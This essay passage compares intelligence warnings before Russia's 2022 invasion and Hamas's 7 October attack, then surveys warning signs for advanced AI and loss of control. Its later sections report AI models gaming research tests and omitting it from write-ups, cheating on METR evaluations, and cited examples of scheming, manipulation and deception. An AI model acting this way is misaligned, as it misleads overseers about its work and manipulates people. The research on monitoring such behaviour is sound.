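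Europeans were also wary because the United States had justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq with intelligence about weapons that did not exist. In 2022 the Americans often hid the origin of their most sensitive reports to protect the source, so allies had to take the reports on trust. One European foreign minister reminded his American counterpart that he had believed Washington in 2003.

Zelensky had the most to lose from an invasion, but also from a false alarm. He feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, and suspected that Putin wanted this. In January he told Ukrainians not to stock up on food and matches. His chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, thought Russia would not risk an open break with the West, and often spoke to Dmitry Kozak, a senior Kremlin official. Any reassurance from Kozak was probably sincere, since a source close to him said he fully realised an invasion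 was coming only three days beforehand.

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the head of Ukraine's armed forces, wanted martial law so that he could move troops legally. Ukraine's security council refused on 22 February and declared a state of emergency instead. Some officers prepared without permission. Military intelligence rented safe houses in Kyiv under cover of a month-long training exercise. When no invasion came, it extended the exercise, much as the Soviets had extended theirs around Czechoslovakia in 1968.

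Zaluzhnyi believes the delay did Ukraine serious harm. A general in military intelligence disagrees, arguing that an open warning would have sent millions fleeing and the country would probably have fallen. Nobody can test either claim, but the general's argument is at least a reason not to treat Zelensky's caution as simply a failure to see the threat. It is a weaker defence of his refusal to let the army prepare quietly.

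### What the warners got wrong

The Americans expected Russia to take Kyiv within a couple of weeks. They planned to help a resistance movement against a Russian occupation, with Ukraine's government in exile or confined to the west of the country. When Oleksii Reznikov, the Ukrainian defence minister, asked for more and better weapons in November 2021, the Pentagon refused. He compared the Americans to people who offer a dying neighbour pity but not expensive medicine.

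They had relied too heavily on Russia's own estimates of its forces, which officers had inflated to please their superiors. They also expected Russia to destroy Ukraine's power and communications networks at the start. The Russians left much of these networks intact because they thought they would soon be running the country, and the working telephones helped Ukrainians organise their defence. Outside experts made similar mistakes, and The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion* describes a Washington think tank's report criticising them.

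This error probably helped the Americans reach the correct warning. People who thought Russia would win quickly could easily imagine Putin invading, whereas those who expected him to fail had more reason to suspect a bluff. The Americans also had much better evidence that he would invade, including the Russian plans for governing Ukraine afterwards.

### The plan Israel already had

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fired more than 4,000 rockets and sent several thousand fighters across the border in over 100 places, by the count in *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024). The fighters overran the headquarters of the Israeli army's Gaza Division, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

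Israeli intelligence had known of a Hamas invasion plan since 2018 and obtained a detailed version in May 2022, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. The plan, which the Israelis code-named Jericho Wall, was 40 pages long, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). It called for Hamas to attack on a Jewish holiday or sabbath, use drones to disable cameras and communications, and then storm military bases and kibbutzim (collective farming villages). The actual attack followed the plan closely and came on a day that was both a sabbath and a holiday.

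In July 2022 the Gaza Division's intelligence officer briefed senior commanders on "The Mass Invasion Plan of Hamas" and called it the gravest threat to the forces there. Most senior officers thought Hamas was using the plan to build up its forces and could not carry it out. The army's operations staff discussed the plan twice that year and took no further measures. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he first heard of the plan after the attack.

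Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the Gaza border, prepared for a much smaller attack. One account puts its worst case at several dozen attackers at six to eight points, while Ynetnews, reporting on the military's investigation, puts it at about 70 attackers at two. The investigators found that about 5,000 people crossed. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that the operations chief on duty that night knew only the 70-man scenario.

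The 9/11 Commission had complained that American analysts never imagined an attack from the enemy's point of view and worked out its warning signs. Israeli analysts did not have to imagine the attack because Israel had Hamas's plan, but Hanauer and Connell found that nobody ordered them to look for signs that Hamas was carrying it out.

Some junior staff reported warning signs anyway. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, reported that battalions of Hamas's elite Nukhba force were practising twice a week to seize kibbutzim. "This is preparation for the real thing," she wrote. A senior officer called her scenario imaginary. Sentries watching the border cameras, most of them young women, reported fighters rehearsing on mock-ups of kibbutzim, an observation post and a tank. One sentry said a commander had threatened her with a court martial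 if she kept talking about it.

Hamas also made its presence at the fence familiar. *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (Ilnai, 2024), an investigation for the newspaper Israel Hayom, quotes a source who said Hamas patrolled the fence with one truck at first, then ten, and eventually thirty every morning. Southern Command officers said the sentries' reports showed no change in Hamas's routine. That may have been true from one week to the next, but over a longer period the routine had changed a great deal, which Grabo's chronologies would have made easy to see.

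Hamas's training alone did not show when it would attack. Intelligence that Israel gathered during the war indicated that Hamas had been close to carrying out the plan at least twice before, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. If Israeli officers had warned of an attack on those dates, they would have been right about the preparations, but their warning would have seemed wrong because no attack came.

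### Israel's list for Gaza

Israel did have a formal list of warning signs for Gaza. By Ilnai's account, Southern Command and the Gaza Division had worked with military intelligence and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to build an "indicators and warnings model" for a Nukhba raid. Its key sign was the fighters' mobile phones losing their signal, because the Israelis expected raiders to approach the border through tunnels.

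The Shin Bet could also detect when Hamas members activated certain Israeli SIM cards, which would give them a more reliable connection inside Israel. Israeli intelligence treated this as an early sign of a limited raid. On the evening of 6 October, Hamas members were activating the cards, and Southern Command's intelligence officer, Colonel A., consulted the model. Unit 8200 and the Shin Bet told him that the Nukhba phones were still visible and their owners were following their normal routines. He told his commander that the other side was more alert than usual, "but I don't understand why".

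The phones were a poor indicator of this attack because most of the fighters received their orders only at about four in the morning and then crossed the border above ground. In 1973, too, the absence of an expected step had falsely reassured Israel.

Ilnai relied largely on unnamed sources and mentioned no scores or weights, so officers may simply have checked whether the phones had vanished. Invented figures show how much that one entry could matter. Suppose the SIM cards tripled the odds of a raid, and that phones would vanish before nine raids in ten but on only one quiet night in a hundred. If the phones stayed visible, the tripled odds would fall about tenfold, to less than a third of where they started. Now suppose half of all raids came above ground, and that phones were no more likely to vanish before those raids than on a quiet night. Visible phones would then cut the tripled odds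 by only about 45 per cent, leaving them about 65 per cent higher than at the start.

It is also unclear how many phones anyone was monitoring. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, an account of the military's published inquiry, reports that Unit 8200 had a policy of not tracking lower-ranking Hamas members and had no location data on them. This is hard to reconcile with what Ilnai's sources said. The Shin Bet may have tracked some of the phones, or officers may have read too much into a small sample.

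Southern Command had also weakened its specialist warning staff. The command's "indications and warnings" department had gathered and studied intelligence to produce specific alerts. In 2018 the command renamed it the "Intelligence Center" and moved its intelligence gathering to the Gaza Division. One source told Ilnai that the centre watched for individual attacks and did not consider how Hamas might start a war, because Israelis assumed that Israel would decide when a war began.

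### The night of 6 October

The Shin Bet's own inquiry found that Hamas members activated 45 SIM cards between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack (Michigan Public, 2025). Officers discounted this because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier. Ilnai reported that far more cards were activated than in the past, but the army and the Shin Bet said in a joint statement, quoted in Israel National News' *Hamas invasion of Israel*, that there were only a few dozen, all of which had been active in earlier incidents. If the official figures are right, the cards alone were weak evidence of a coming attack.

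The military's investigators counted at least five warning signs that night, including suspicious movements of Hamas's rockets. Officers explained each by recalling a similar event that had not led to an attack. They also thought Hamas might fear an Israeli attack, since leaked details of a recent cabinet meeting suggested that Israel was considering killing Hamas's leaders. In 1973 the Israelis had similarly attributed Syria's build-up to fear of an Israeli attack.

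Comparing the signs one at a time did not show how often they had all appeared together. If each of five unrelated signs appeared on one in ten nights without an attack, all five would appear together on only one such night in 100,000. A Hamas exercise could produce several signs at once, so in practice they would coincide much more often. The officers still needed to compare the full set of signs that night with those from earlier exercises, but the investigators found that the officers made no structured assessment.

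Some evidence was reassuring. Fridays at the fence had been violent all summer, but Friday 6 October was so quiet that one intelligence officer had nothing to put in his daily report. Unusual calm can also be a sign of a coming attack, but nobody seems to have treated it as one that day.

At about 3.30 a.m. the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, presented three indicators to senior officials and mentioned a surprise raid as one possibility, according to Israel National News' *October 7 invasion*. The main instruction was to improve readiness without moving tanks or sending up aircraft, to avoid provoking Hamas. The Shin Bet sent a small team south. Intelligence officers did not declare even the lowest level of alert. The 671 soldiers on the border stayed at their normal readiness, and Hamas killed 157 of them.

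The army also wanted to hide its sources. Hamas watched Israeli movements, and a visible alert might have revealed that Israel could detect the SIM cards. Even senior officers received only some of the information, and the commander of the air force received none. The investigators concluded that the army could have raised its readiness without exposing anything, and that a single authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond said that an hour's notice would have let him place his troops and block the roads.

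These findings come mainly from the army's and the Shin Bet's investigations of themselves. The army had a separate panel examine how its officers handled the Jericho Wall plan, but the panel could not investigate politicians. *October 7th massacre* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that the panel's head, the retired general Roni Numa, blamed reliance on technology. Israelis were still waiting for a state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

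### Why the outcomes differed

Russia was preparing the kind of attack that the old military lists describe. It had to move an army, supply it and keep it in the field for months, so the Americans had time to notice one sign, look for others and consult their allies. Hamas's fighters already lived beside the border. The Jerusalem Post reported that some had weapons at home or in packed bags. They could gather at mosques before dawn without attracting much attention. According to the Israeli investigators, only dozens of people knew of the attack at first, hundreds by Friday evening and thousands overnight.

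This can't be the whole explanation, because the French and Germans saw the Russian army and still expected no full invasion. They thought Putin was too sensible to attack. The Israelis thought Hamas wanted calm and the income from Gazans working in Israel, and that it was incapable of a large assault. Evidence that Hamas was training should have weakened the belief that it was incapable, but officers who were sure of its intentions dismissed the training as a show. According to the German broadcaster DW, the military's inquiry found that nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?"

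Israel had tried to arrange such a discussion. In September 2023 it set up "red teams", groups assigned to challenge accepted views, to re-examine its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of the month they largely agreed that Hamas's leader did not want to escalate. Their further conclusions were due in November, the month after Hamas attacked.

A false alarm would also have disrupted Ukraine far more than Israel. Martial law would have affected all of Ukraine, perhaps for months, while Israel needed only to wake the soldiers on one border. Earlier in 2023, the Gaza Division had sent out special forces, helicopters and drones after a warning of an imminent attack, but no attack followed. Ilnai gives no evidence that this made the division's commander more reluctant to act in October, although similar experience had weakened the Israeli chief of staff's position in 1973.

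The need to protect a source made an alert harder to justify. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alert does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 100 units if an attack came. It is worth ordering when the chance of attack is above 1 per cent. If the alert would also expose a source, doing another 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 21 per cent. The Americans faced the same problem over Ukraine and spent weeks working out what they could release. Finkelman had a few hours, so he would have needed a way, prepared in advance, to raise the alert without revealing the reason.

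### Grading the warnings

In *Beyond the Binary*, the political scientist Nikki Ikani (2025) argues against verdicts such as calling Ukraine a success and Israel a failure. She points out that people apply these labels afterwards, usually without defining them. If analysts detect a threat and report it properly but leaders ignore them, calling this an "intelligence failure" blames the wrong people and leads to the wrong reforms. She also thinks that such labels damage later warnings. Officials in Paris and Berlin remembered Iraq as a complete intelligence failure, so they discounted what the Americans told them about Ukraine.

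Ikani assesses a warning on three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension covers whether the warning reached the people who could act. The political dimension covers whether those people took it seriously and considered what to do. Ikani rates each dimension as a full success, a near success, a moderate mixture of success and failure, a significant failure or a complete failure.

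She judges the American warning to Biden a success because he received it in time, understood it and accepted it, even though it did not stop the invasion. She calls the 7 October attack a strategic surprise but does not grade it. The other grades below apply her definitions to the evidence from both cases.

| Warning | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Biden, that Russia would invade | Full success | Full success | Full success |
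| To Biden, on how the war would go | Moderate | Full success | Full success |
| To Zelensky, that Russia would invade | Near success | Near success | Significant failure |
| To Israeli commanders, about Jericho Wall | Moderate | Significant failure | Complete failure |
| Among Israeli commanders on the last night | Significant failure | Significant failure | Significant failure |

The second row shows a problem with counting each dimension as a separate success. Biden's officials heard and believed the forecast that Ukraine would soon collapse, which was one reason they withheld weapons. The forecast was wrong, and it did more harm because analysts communicated it well and officials were receptive.

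The Israeli grades are harder to assign. Hanauer and Connell put most of the blame on leaders who rejected what junior analysts told them, but some of those leaders never received the warnings. Three weeks before the attack, Unit 8200 compiled a report describing rehearsals for taking hostages. It went to the Gaza Division's intelligence staff but not to Southern Command's. Halevi had not heard of the plan, so nobody can say whether he would have acted on it.

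Ikani's scheme also grades each warning separately, so it does not count how often the same people raised false alarms. An agency that predicted an invasion every month would eventually earn a high analytical grade. Analysts would need to record false alarms alongside the grades.

Her approach is most useful for deciding what to fix. After 1973 Israel blamed its central research staff for clinging to a theory. It gave the commands and divisions on the borders more intelligence officers and more authority, so that people close to the enemy could contradict headquarters. Fifty years later, Southern Command and the Gaza Division had their own analysts and many intercepted communications, but their senior intelligence officers shared headquarters' belief that Hamas did not want a war.

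## The first lists of warning signs for advanced AI, and which signs have appeared (2017–2026)

Researchers have had to guess which advances would come shortly before machines could do most intellectual work as well as people, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). They have no past case to study and no captured plan like the Hamas attack plan that Israel had. Most entries on their first lists were abilities that somebody would have to build. Developers usually announce such advances, so the signs were easy to see, but people disagreed about what they meant.

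### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI for more than fifteen years, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign would ever settle whether such AI was near. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five never reacted, although the smoke made them cough.

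Yudkowsky thought each student was looking at the others' calm faces and trying to look calm too. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell, since most alarms are false. But when a bell rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected plenty of evidence that advanced AI was coming, but no shared signal that would let people act on it without fear of looking foolish.

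Yudkowsky's first reason was that even leading experts had misjudged breakthroughs shortly before achieving them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky argued that people with only average knowledge of a field would do worse. He chose experts who were wrong just before a success, which makes forecasting look more hopeless than it is. He acknowledged that others had said "fifty years" and been right, but he thought that being right and being wrong feel the same to the forecaster.

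At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them suggested scoring 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the bag because it is too large", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. At the time, the best systems scored 50 to 60 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71 per cent in February 2019, and other systems passed 90 per cent later that year. The forecast was therefore probably correct, but systems reached the score only months after the two years ended.

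Yudkowsky also cited a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would outperform people. The typical answer was 44 or 121 years away, depending on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked again in late 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and the answers to the two wordings were still almost 70 years apart, at 2047 and 2116.

His last reason was that, among the tasks that seem to need great intelligence, machines will tend to master first the ones that are easier than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess needs little general intelligence. A sceptic can therefore always reply, sometimes correctly, that the latest milestone was a poor test.

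A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that researchers choose a somewhat arbitrary milestone and practise a response to it. People obey fire alarms partly because their schools drilled them to, so similar drills might lead people to act when the milestone is reached, even if the evidence is disputed.

### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, then the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, offered a list of milestones in February 2020. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints his article with a critic's objections. He named four:

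- AI that formulates its own learning problems, like a person who decides to learn to drive, plans the practice and notices what went wrong
- cars that drive themselves as well as people do
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues
- a limited Turing test, such as a substantive conversation with Amazon's Alexa on a rich topic

He excluded the full Turing test, in which a person cannot tell a machine from a human in conversation, because passing it would mean that human-level AI had already arrived. He also excluded victories at games such as Go, because human engineers had done most of the work.

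Etzioni wrote that if a canary died, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI should not cross. Until then, he agreed with the researcher Andrew Ng that fear of evil AI was like worry about overpopulation on Mars. The critic replied that a dead canary can't mean both that human-level AI is close and that there is plenty of time, and compared Etzioni's approach to waiting for a local outbreak before paying for any preparation against pandemics. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's notes on the article, argued in Etzioni's favour that engineers would have to solve simpler versions of the safety problem before putting self-driving cars and AI doctors into everyday use, though the solutions might not work for AGI.

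Etzioni was reassured that none of the signs on the list had appeared. That is justified only if AI must pass the listed steps before it becomes dangerous, and he gave no reason to think that a machine must be able to drive before it can write software or do research.

### A map of what depends on what

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic way to choose warning signs, or "canaries". Experts list the milestones on the way to some feared or hoped-for event, then draw arrows between them. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. The best canaries are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that everything beyond them depends on. Cremer and Whittlestone advised asking researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, rather than about the route to human-level AI, which nobody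 knows.

They tried this with interviews in which 25 experts had described what machine learning still lacked. Their map had about thirty milestones and yielded three canaries: abstract representations whose parts a system can recombine, flexible memory, and reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as intentions. Flexible memory means storing knowledge in a form the system can retrieve and update when it learns something new. The table gives their reasons for each arrow to or from flexible memory.

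| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| Abstract representations → flexible memory | Raw experience is too bulky to store, so the system must compress it |
| Flexible memory → reinterpreting old data | The system must find and alter what it stored |
| Flexible memory → learning from changing data | Old records need correcting as new data arrive |
| Flexible memory → continual learning | The same, over a long period |
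| Flexible memory → acting where rewards come late | The system must remember which past actions paid off |
| Flexible memory → analogy | To compare two situations, the system must recall the first |

If the map is right, a breakthrough in flexible memory should lead to progress in five other areas, which makes it a better sign than an isolated feat such as winning at chess. But the number of arrows depends partly on how finely the experts divide the milestones. Learning from changing data and continual learning are closely related, and if the experts had merged them, flexible memory would have had one fewer arrow even though the facts were the same.

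Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and called the map "far from definitive". They also recognized that a canary might lead to the later milestones too quickly for anyone to prepare. They suggested adding timing estimates to future maps, although American analysts had dropped timings from most of their lists because they could not predict them.

### Markers of a dangerous system

In *AI Systems of Concern* (2023), Matteucci, Avin and colleagues wanted signs that a regulator could look for in a particular system. They thought the danger came from high capability combined with a cluster of traits they called "Property X": acting like an agent, planning far ahead, and understanding how to gain influence over events. They admitted that nobody could yet measure Property X.

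They therefore proposed a two-stage check. A regulator would first look at nine markers, most of them rough signs of capability: computing power, model size, software, physical facilities such as data centres, training time, data, the degree of human supervision, whether the system behaves as its operators expect, and how well people understand how it works. Only systems that stood out would go through the expensive tests for Property X. This is like using an inexpensive alarm to decide when to send reconnaissance aircraft.

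To illustrate the idea, they rated seven existing systems. They rated GATO, a Google DeepMind model that could play games, chat and control a robot arm, as high in Property X, and ChatGPT as low to medium because it had "no agency". Developers have since turned chatbots into AI agents by training them on longer tasks and giving them tools. A regulator who relied on the 2023 rating would have missed this change, so such ratings have to be repeated whenever developers connect a model to something new.

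### Capability thresholds

Starting in 2023, the leading AI developers published safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Each company chooses both the warning sign and its response in advance. Developers have since changed how they define these thresholds, for example the ones for automated AI research.

| Developer | Earlier definition | Later definition |
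|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: early signs that a model can copy and sustain itself, shown by success on half of a set of test tasks | 2024: a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| OpenAI | 2023: a model can do new, open-ended research tasks on the company's own code | 2025: a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
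| Google DeepMind | 2024: a model could make algorithms improve about three times as fast | 2025: a model could make AI progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate |

The later definitions are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. Anyone can check whether a model passed half of a fixed set of tasks. To judge whether a model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied partly on the opinions of its own staff. In February 2026 it reported that none of 16 employees thought Claude Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement within three months. When Anthropic rewrote its policy that month, it acknowledged that it was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

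OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement includes what the company calls a leading indicator and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is models improving by a full generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A company that waited for the lagging indicator would have tactical warning at best, because the feared acceleration would already be under way.

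The developer usually defines the sign, runs the test and announces the result. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google DeepMind lists both of its AI-research thresholds as "not reached" for Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at about 30 per cent. A model could cross a threshold without anyone reporting it.

### Which signs have appeared

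The table checks Etzioni's four canaries, and a sample from the other lists, against the position in December 2026.

| Sign | Proposed by | Has it appeared? | What people did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive conversation | Etzioni | Yes, from November 2022 | Public warnings, a summit and new testing institutes in 2023 |
| Human-level driving | Etzioni | In some cities, from the early 2020s | Road-safety regulation |
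| AI doctors | Etzioni | In simulated cases, by October 2026 | No known change of course over AGI |
| Formulating learning problems | Etzioni | Partly, from about 2024 | Developers added thresholds for AI research |
| Mathematical reasoning | Cremer and Whittlestone | Yes, by 2026 at the latest | No known change of course over AGI |
| Flexible memory | Cremer and Whittlestone | Disputed | None |
| Little human supervision | Matteucci and colleagues | Yes, by 2026 | More outside testing of agents |
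| Serious help with biological weapons | Developers | Not ruled out since 2025 | Stricter safeguards |

Conversation was the first sign to appear and caused the strongest reaction. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three years after Etzioni's article. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for six months, but none did. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said he no longer thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In November Britain held an international summit and set up an institute to test models.

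This was closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky had expected. After 2023 a prominent researcher could express alarm about AI without much embarrassment, but there was still no agreement on how near the danger was or what to do about it. Yudkowsky had also predicted that talk of AGI would become respectable only "very soon before the end", and nobody can judge this prediction until the date of the end is known.

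Whether the canaries for driving and medicine have appeared depends on how strictly one reads them. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix eight months after Etzioni wrote, and by 2025 it was giving more than 200,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, with fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Its cars still drove only in areas the company had mapped. In October 2026, Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its system had correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases, compared with 36 per cent for generalist doctors with reference materials. The system asked questions and ordered tests, as Etzioni required, but the patients were simulated.

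AI has clearly reached the mathematical milestone, which Cremer and Whittlestone described as the ability to find and follow proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof the next month.

Flexible memory is harder to judge. In July 2026 *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described a test in which models repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. The group saw little evidence that the models learned from experience. In November, however, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out, and 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to it. The best models had scored under 1 per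 cent in March. Both results may be right, because working out a new game differs somewhat from improving over many attempts.

If AI still lacks flexible memory, the map has a problem, because models have become good at analogy, which was supposed to depend on it. They may have got there by a route the map doesn't show, for instance by rereading very long notes. Analysts who treated flexible memory as a necessary step would have been wrongly reassured by its absence, much as the Israelis were when the Hamas phones stayed visible.

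Supervision has declined as AI agents have taken on longer tasks. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this figure rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by early 2026, doubling every four or five months. Agents have also behaved in ways their operators did not expect, most seriously in the break-ins of 2026.

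The developers' thresholds led to the clearest change in behavior. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies acted without proof that their models were this dangerous, because they had already written down what they would do in case of doubt.

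### Signs that people redefined

Some signs were interpreted differently once machines had met them, and Winograd schemas were the first. Etzioni cited Alexa's failure on such a question as evidence that human-level AI was far off, although researchers at his own institute had built one of the systems that scored above 90 per cent on the schemas the year before. Specialists later concluded that a system could do well on the schemas without much common sense.

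The same happened with the Turing test. By October 2020, soon after the release of GPT-3, Etzioni was discussing a better version of it in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, instructed to play a character. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Etzioni's article implied that people should then conclude that human-level AI had arrived, but few did, and many objected that five minutes was too short.

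Such objections may be correct, since a machine can pass a test in an easier way than the test's designers imagined. They are more convincing if someone raised them before the machine passed. Yudkowsky had imagined that in the last years before AGI, sceptics would point out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and sceptics point to other abilities instead.

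Developers' revisions raise the same question. Anthropic and OpenAI replaced their early autonomy thresholds before announcing that any model had crossed them, which makes the changes look more like corrections than evasions. But when a company changes a definition as its models approach the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an evasion unless the company also keeps publishing results against the old definition.

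### Watching for automated AI research

The sign that now gets the most attention is AI that can do AI research without people. Each generation of models could then help build a better one, and progress might become too fast for anyone to oversee. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty research tasks as indicators of this. Epoch used its own judgement to rate how far AI already automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5.

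*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test in which Epoch had AI models attempt a whole research project. Epoch picked a recent human invention, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the method, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialized chips and asked them to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

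Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for this. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all. Two newer models still could not match the human method, although they had probably seen it in their training data.

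Other tests gave similar results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In December, Yi and Gosai (2026) scored 13 models on 45 research tasks in *Introducing RSI Bench*. The scores measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score each model closed. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 29.7 per cent. That may understate its ability, because a perfect score was impossible on some of the tasks.

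The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reached a much more urgent conclusion in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If they are right, Etzioni's fourth canary will have given about five years' notice. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

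The two findings are compatible because Epoch asked whether AI could complete a project alone, whereas a company can use AI to speed up its research while people still choose the ideas. In a hypothetical project where AI makes half the work ten times faster and doesn't help with the other half, the project takes 55 per cent as long as before. Research then goes about 1.8 times as fast, even though AI could not have finished any project by itself.

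Epoch also measured two models' ability at a single point in time, while the AI Futures Project was forecasting a year ahead. Owen and Bye wrote that progress had been exceptionally fast. ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped between March and November, so a poor score today is weak evidence about next year. Suppose models had an 80 per cent chance of failing Epoch's test in October 2026 if automated research were coming in 2027, and a 98 per cent chance if it were not. Their failure would then cut the odds of automated research in 2027 by less than a fifth.

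A speed-up is weak evidence too, since it would probably appear even if AI were about to get stuck on the half of the work that it can't yet do. It is also hard to measure. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still be just as bad at estimating their own speed.

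The models are also getting harder to measure directly. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

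Epoch plans to repeat its test, and forecasters would learn more from a sharp rise from 15 per cent than they did from the first score. Each round must use a new human invention, because models soon learn the old one from their training data.

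## Intelligence-style lists for loss of control of AI (2026)

Tests of ability show what an AI system could do if people lost control of it, but not whether they are about to lose control. In 2026 several groups looked for warning signs of this in how AI systems behave, and some, including the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, took their method directly from military intelligence. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) cites Patton's 1959 paper and the RAND researchers' work on cyber attack, and keeps the old distinction between an indicator and an indication.

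### IST's seven indicators

The list grew out of a working group of people from AI companies, safety research organisations, universities and policy institutes. The group wanted to know whether any AI "warning shots" had already occurred and how anyone would recognise one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues relied mainly on four closed meetings of this group between April and October 2025. They also interviewed researchers and engineers, and ran two exercises in which participants talked through a crisis at an AI company.

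They define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse the results. They call this state hypothetical and concede that there is no hard evidence yet that AI could reach it. The table gives their seven indicators. The examples of resource acquisition and drift are invented, and the others come from experiments and tests they cite.

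| Indicator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing an unintended goal while appearing to behave well | A model goes along with its training so that the training will not change its preferences |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | A chatbot trained on user feedback manipulates the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible and treats the rest normally |
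| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | GPT-4 tells a hired worker that it has poor eyesight, so that he will solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines |
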